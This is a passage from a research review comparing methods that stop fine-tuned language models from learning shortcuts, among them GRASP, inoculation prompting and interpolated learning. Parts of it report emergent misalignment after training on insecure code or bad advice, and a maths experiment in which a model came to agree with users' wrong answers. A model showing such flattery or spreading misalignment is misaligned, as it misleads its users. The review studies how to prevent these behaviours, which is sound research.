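| Challenge set | Hard inference examples, in Wu and colleagues' trial; ContextLift's questions with a cue | Negation, after training on edited SNLI pairs; most unseen edits of SNLI |
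| New task | None | General knowledge questions, which ContextLift left about the same |
| Unseen shortcut | Synthetic pictures; sentences from everyday chats | Ordinary image questions, after training on synthetic pictures |

Variety in the training data seems to be one difference between the trials that succeeded and those that failed. Reversing the sentiment of a film review changes many words, and Wu and colleagues generated entirely new pairs, whereas the SNLI edits were often small and repetitive. Variety in the misleading features probably mattered in SpuriVerse too, where accuracy on unseen features rose as the training data covered more features.

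The examples also have to make the intended rule the best explanation of the answers. ContextLift did this because the request still reliably predicted the answer, while the topic no longer did. The synthetic pictures did not, because a model could fit them as well by avoiding the obvious answer as by learning the intended rule. The edits to verbs in SNLI made other meaningful words look irrelevant. Counting how often one feature occurs with each label would not reveal either problem.

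Whether edited data appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Edited inference data appeared useful when compared with the 1,700 original pairs, but not when compared with 8,300 ordinary ones. In the ContextLift trial, however, Mai and Kaczér ruled out both the amount of training and the repetition of examples as explanations for the gain.

The evidence in the table is weakest for new tasks. Ravuru and Srivastava's balanced retraining mostly lowered accuracy on them, and the gains reported in the ICD trial were not clearly due to balancing. None of the trials in the table tested whether removing a shortcut from one text task makes a model better at another.

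## Trials that change the training procedure and leave the data alone

Some methods keep the biased examples and change what the model learns from them. They are especially useful when no example contradicts the shortcut, because reweighting the examples can't separate a feature from an answer it always accompanies.

### Finding the spurious factor in the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues designed GRASP for fine-tuning data in which many examples share an unwanted trait, such as the persona that they hold responsible for emergent misalignment. Nobody has to name the trait. The method has three steps:

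1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA as usual. For each weight matrix that LoRA affects, record the total change, ΔW.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to break ΔW into a sum of simple changes, ordered by size. The largest consists of a direction v, which the matrix responds to in its input, and a direction u, which it then adds to its output. GRASP treats this pair as the spurious factor.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and train again from the pretrained one. Before each update, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along the pair:

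g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The gradient g is the change in the weights computed from the current examples, and ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of it lies along the pair. If the gradient has a component of length 3 along the pair and another of length 4 at right angles to it, only the component of length 4 remains.

GRASP relies on three assumptions:

- The spurious factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though with varying strength.
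- The task is complex, so its own push is spread over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords written into the program.
- The spurious factor surprises the pretrained model, so its push is much stronger than the task's.

Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the pair from step 2 is close to the true spurious factor. If A is the agreement between the two, with 1 for a perfect match, then

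A ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − (a term that shrinks as 1/√N)

Here m is the size of the task's average push, a is the average strength of the spurious push, r is the number of directions the task is spread over, and N is the number of examples. If the task's push is a fifth as strong as the spurious one and covers 16 directions, the middle term is 0.1. With enough examples, the agreement is then about 0.9 or higher.

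The assumption about surprise is the most doubtful, because data that teach a model a new skill are also surprising to it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply when its assumptions fail, and they count this as a strength. But the algorithm still removes the largest change, even if that change reflects the task. They suggest inspecting the change first to judge whether it is worth removing, which requires some of the prior knowledge that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

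The assumption of a common direction also fits a persona better than it fits word overlap. In MNLI, pairs that share most of their words but aren't entailments counteract the overlap shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test GRASP on inference or paraphrase data.

### What GRASP achieved

They tested GRASP on insecure code, bad medical advice and politically skewed financial advice:

| Training | Unwanted behaviour | Intended task |
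|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Insecure code, GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| Insecure code, GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice, ordinary | 2.7% | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Medical advice, GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial advice, ordinary | 47.3% | 0.77 out of 5 |
| Financial advice, GRASP | 39.7% | 0.99 out of 5 |

The measure of unwanted behaviour for code and medicine is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent ones. For financial advice, it is the probability of a right-leaning answer on topics such as healthcare and gun control.

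The "intended task" for code is writing programs with security flaws, and for medicine it is giving subtly bad advice in the style of the training data. GRASP therefore aims to confine bad behaviour to one area rather than correct it, as ContextLift does by adding examples.

The code trial used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which wrote vulnerable code in 39.9% of cases before fine-tuning. Ordinary training took about two passes through the data. After the same number of passes, GRASP did worse on the task than ordinary training, and it needed a third pass to come close. A variant that used labelled answers to find the direction left 3.3% of answers misaligned after two passes, so working without labels did not make GRASP's results worse here.

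The evidence from medicine is more limited. Each 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 800 answers to general questions, so the drop in misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% is a drop from roughly 20 answers to 4.

For the political trial, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer by 13.7 percentage points, and GRASP limited the rise to 6.1 points. The paper also reports better financial advice with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods made the advice worse than the pretrained model's, which scored 1.69, but GRASP prevented about a quarter of the decline.

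The researchers could easily have compared GRASP with rebalancing in this trial. They had already used GPT-4o to label the political lean of 16,358 documents, of which only 2,385 were right-leaning, so they could have trained a model on a less skewed sample of the same size. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether GRASP has any advantage over choosing better data.

### Removing the correlation and keeping the feature

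Earlier methods delete, or ablate, an unwanted direction from a model's internal activity. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the pretrained model may need that direction for the task. For example, a model that could no longer represent political slant might struggle to explain how two parties differ on tax. GRASP keeps what the pretrained model already represents along the direction and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it.

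The medical trial gives this argument mixed support. Ablating the direction while the model answered questions cut misalignment to 0.3%, but the score for following the training style fell from 2.28 to 1.18, and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions. Ablating it during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned and raised the style score to 2.85, higher than GRASP's, so deleting a direction doesn't always harm performance on the task.

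### Asking for the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues illustrate this in *Inoculation Prompting* with training answers that are always in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts say that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is absent.

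Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on a planted correlation in restaurant reviews. Llama 3 8B Instruct had to rate the sentiment of each review from 0 to 4. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, such as food or ambiance. The researchers selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 0 to 2. They reversed the correlation in the test, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

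If all five scores are equally common, knowing whether a review mentions ambiance provides 0.97 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the score. Every favourable review in the data mentions ambiance and no unfavourable one does, so reweighting the reviews could not reduce this to zero without dropping some of the scores altogether. Rebalancing would require new or rewritten reviews.

The inoculation instructions told the model about the correlation, for instance that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. Wichers and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing exact values, but the order is clear:

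- Training on data without the correlation gave the best results.
- Training on the biased data with the best inoculation instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the correlation had cost.
- Even the worst inoculation instruction did substantially better than ordinary training followed by an instruction at test time that all scores are possible regardless of category.

The test-time instruction, a form of in-context debiasing, made only a small difference. This supports Sun and colleagues' argument that a prompt doesn't reliably undo a shortcut learned in fine-tuning. But the instruction didn't mention ambiance, so a more explicit warning might have worked better.

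### Why an instruction can prevent learning

Wichers and colleagues explain the effect by what is left for training to teach. If the instruction already makes the model favour reviews that mention ambiance, the biased answers are less surprising and the weights have less reason to change. They express this in a simple model:

T_after = T_before + k(T_data − T_prompted)

T is the strength of the unwanted trait, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. T_before and T_after are its strength with ordinary prompts before and after training, T_data is the level that the training answers reward, and T_prompted is the level that the instruction produces in the untrained model. The factor k measures how much of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it.

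Suppose T_before is 10 and ordinary training on the data would raise the trait to 80. If the instruction already raises it to 70, training has only 10 points to add, and the trait ends at 20 when k is 1. The same formula predicts that if the instruction also brings out a wanted trait, it will stop the model from learning that trait. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and empathetic, an instruction to be playful also prevented it from learning empathy.

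The formula suggests choosing the instruction that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly before training. In the restaurant experiment, the correlation between accuracy after training and how strongly the instruction had brought out the trait beforehand was 0.90. In three other settings, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69, so the rule is only a rough guide.

An instruction's effect can depend heavily on its wording. In one of these settings, Gemma 2B learned to solve greatest-common-divisor problems from conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right. Ordinary training made it agree with wrong answers too. An instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct reduced this tendency, but the same instruction with "respond" in place of "behave" was much less effective.

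Successful instructions usually made performance slightly worse on the trained problems and better on a different kind of maths problem. This is a rare case in which preventing an unwanted habit was followed by better results on another task. The two tasks are closely related, so the result is little evidence of transfer between less similar tasks, such as from paraphrase to general reasoning.

### When the model ties its learning to the instruction

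Inoculation might also work because a model that always sees the same instruction in training learns to use everything it was taught, wanted or unwanted, only when that instruction is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that even arbitrary fixed prompts can have this effect. Rewording the inoculation instruction from example to example restored the wanted trait in ordinary use, but also brought back more of the unwanted one.

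This explanation doesn't account for the whole result in the restaurant experiment. Wichers and colleagues also trained models with instructions about irrelevant topics, such as shoe size, and these worked much less well than instructions about ambiance. Still, an apparent reduction in a shortcut may partly reflect a general failure to apply what the model learned, so a trial should also measure the wanted skill.

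Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* combines inoculation with a form of rebalancing. In its data, 95% of the examples show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and the other 5% are clean, showing only the wanted one. Inoculating all of them let the unwanted trait leak out. The paper's remedy treats the two kinds of example differently and repeats the clean ones until they make up a quarter of the training data. On average over five setups, this reduced the leakage to the level of training on clean data alone, and the model retained more of the wanted trait.

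Inoculation has other limits. It is a form of prior-knowledge debiasing, because someone must be able to describe the unwanted rule in advance. Longer training appeared to weaken the effect in some settings. When a prompt told the restaurant model to rely on ambiance, it did so more than an ordinarily trained model, so it could still use the shortcut.

### Mixing in examples that break the shortcut

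Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, change the model's representations during training. First, they train a small model on the biased data, on the theory that it will mostly learn shortcuts. They treat the examples that it gets wrong as the minority that break the shortcut. Whenever the main model trains on a majority example x_i, the method picks a minority example x_j with the same label and mixes their representations:

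z = (1 − λ)f(x_i) + λf(x_j)

Here f(x) is the model's vector for a text, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the original example always makes up at least half of the mixture. For example, an entailed MNLI pair with high word overlap might be mixed with an entailed pair that shares few words. This makes overlap a weaker clue and keeps the label correct.

Their comparison includes two methods that count as rebalancing. One gives extra weight to examples that an initial model got wrong. The other retrains only the final layer on balanced data. The table shows BERT's accuracy, averaged over five runs, with the figures for CivilComments taken from its minority groups:

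| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 90.2% | 33.8% | 63.5% |
| Extra weight | 84.1% | 71.8% | 89.3% | 52.5% | 69.9% |
| Final layer retrained | 84.4% | 72.3% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 69.8% |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6% | 75.6% | 89.8% | 56.9% | 73.9% |

Interpolated learning did best on all three tests of the shortcuts and lost less than half a point on MNLI and QQP. The PAWS result is still poor, since always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69% on the Quora part.

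Average accuracy on other datasets for the same tasks also rose, from 69.3% to 72.4%. Larger models improved too, including T5 with 3 billion parameters, whose score on HANS rose from 78.9% to 84.5%. None of the models was a modern chat model.

Korakakis and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it makes shortcut features harder to extract from the model's representations. For word overlap, however, the extraction score fell only from 2.9 to 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. The model still represented overlap almost as clearly as before, but overlap caused fewer errors. This fits Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' view that a model can keep a feature while losing its correlation with the label.

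### Trimming the update after training

Spectral compression needs no second training run. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tune all of a model's weights, subtract the original weights, and apply the decomposition used in GRASP to the difference. They keep the largest components and discard the rest, known as the tail.

They tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets: MNLI, QQP, CivilComments and FEVER. In all 12 combinations, it reduced the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails, by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. They claim in the abstract up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but the largest cut, 68%, is only about threefold.

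The method also depends on labels more than Sun and Troitskii suggest. The trimming uses none, but the best results came from keeping between 5% and 20% of the components, depending on the model and dataset. Sun and Troitskii chose these percentages using evaluation data that marked which examples broke the shortcut, so a user without such data wouldn't know how many components to keep.

GRASP removes the largest component as the spurious factor, while spectral compression keeps it as the task. Each choice may suit its own data. A persona that appears in most examples, and to which the model initially assigns low probability, could produce the largest change, whereas a cue with many exceptions could produce a weaker one. The type of fine-tuning also matters, since Sun and Troitskii found that models trained with LoRA, which GRASP uses, did not show the same advantage on CivilComments. Applying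 either method to the wrong kind of bias could remove the task and keep the shortcut.

Trimming can also raise accuracy simply by undoing the fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii planted a correlation by putting a marker before every negative IMDB review, which made the model's accuracy fall to about 51% on a test where the marker was uninformative. Trimming raised it to 87%, but the original model had scored about 88% before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that a partial return to the original model may also explain some of the results on natural data.

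### Correcting reward models

Ye and colleagues applied a similar correction to reward models, changing the training objective so that scores would vary less with features such as length and an agreeable tone. They report that the corrected reward models were more accurate on data unlike the training set, and that chat models trained with their scores relied less on shortcuts.

Shinoda and colleagues leave the trained weights unchanged and intervene on neurons while the reward model scores a response. They aim to correct errors like those FsfairX made when the better response was shorter. The intervention requires features that can be measured in advance, and it must not suppress useful information. Balanced preference data would face the same difficulty.

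### How these methods compare with rebalancing

The table compares the methods with ICD:

| Method | Needed beforehand | Extra work | Loss on the intended task | Most distant test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD | A feature that a program or model can measure | Search, rewriting and a second fine-tuning run | About half a point on MNLI and QQP | New tasks |
| GRASP | No named feature, but three strong assumptions | A second fine-tuning run | 1.6 points on insecure code, with an extra pass | Unwanted traits on unrelated topics |
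| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted rule | Trying out instructions | Small in the maths experiment | Another kind of maths problem |
| Interpolated learning | Some examples that break the shortcut | About five hours of training instead of four | Less than half a point on MNLI and QQP | Other datasets for the same tasks |
| Spectral compression | Labelled examples for choosing how much to keep | A decomposition, but no retraining | Under 2 points, by selection | Balanced groups from the same datasets |

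The tests of GRASP used questions unrelated to code or medicine, but they measured whether a bad trait had spread rather than whether the model had become better at a new task. ICD is the only method in the table with results on broad benchmarks such as MMLU, although its trial did not establish that balancing caused those gains.

None of these studies compares its method with ICD or with any other dataset rewritten to balance a feature. The closest comparisons gave mixed results. Clean data beat inoculation prompting in the restaurant experiment, but interpolated learning beat both forms of rebalancing on HANS and PAWS.

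The number of distinct exceptions in the training data may explain the difference. The clean restaurant data included real reviews that broke the link between ambiance and sentiment. Giving rare examples extra weight makes the same few exceptions count for more, while interpolation combines each of them with many other examples. If so, the fairest comparison for interpolated learning would be training on a dataset with many new exceptions, such as entailed pairs that share few words, which Korakakis and colleagues did not include.
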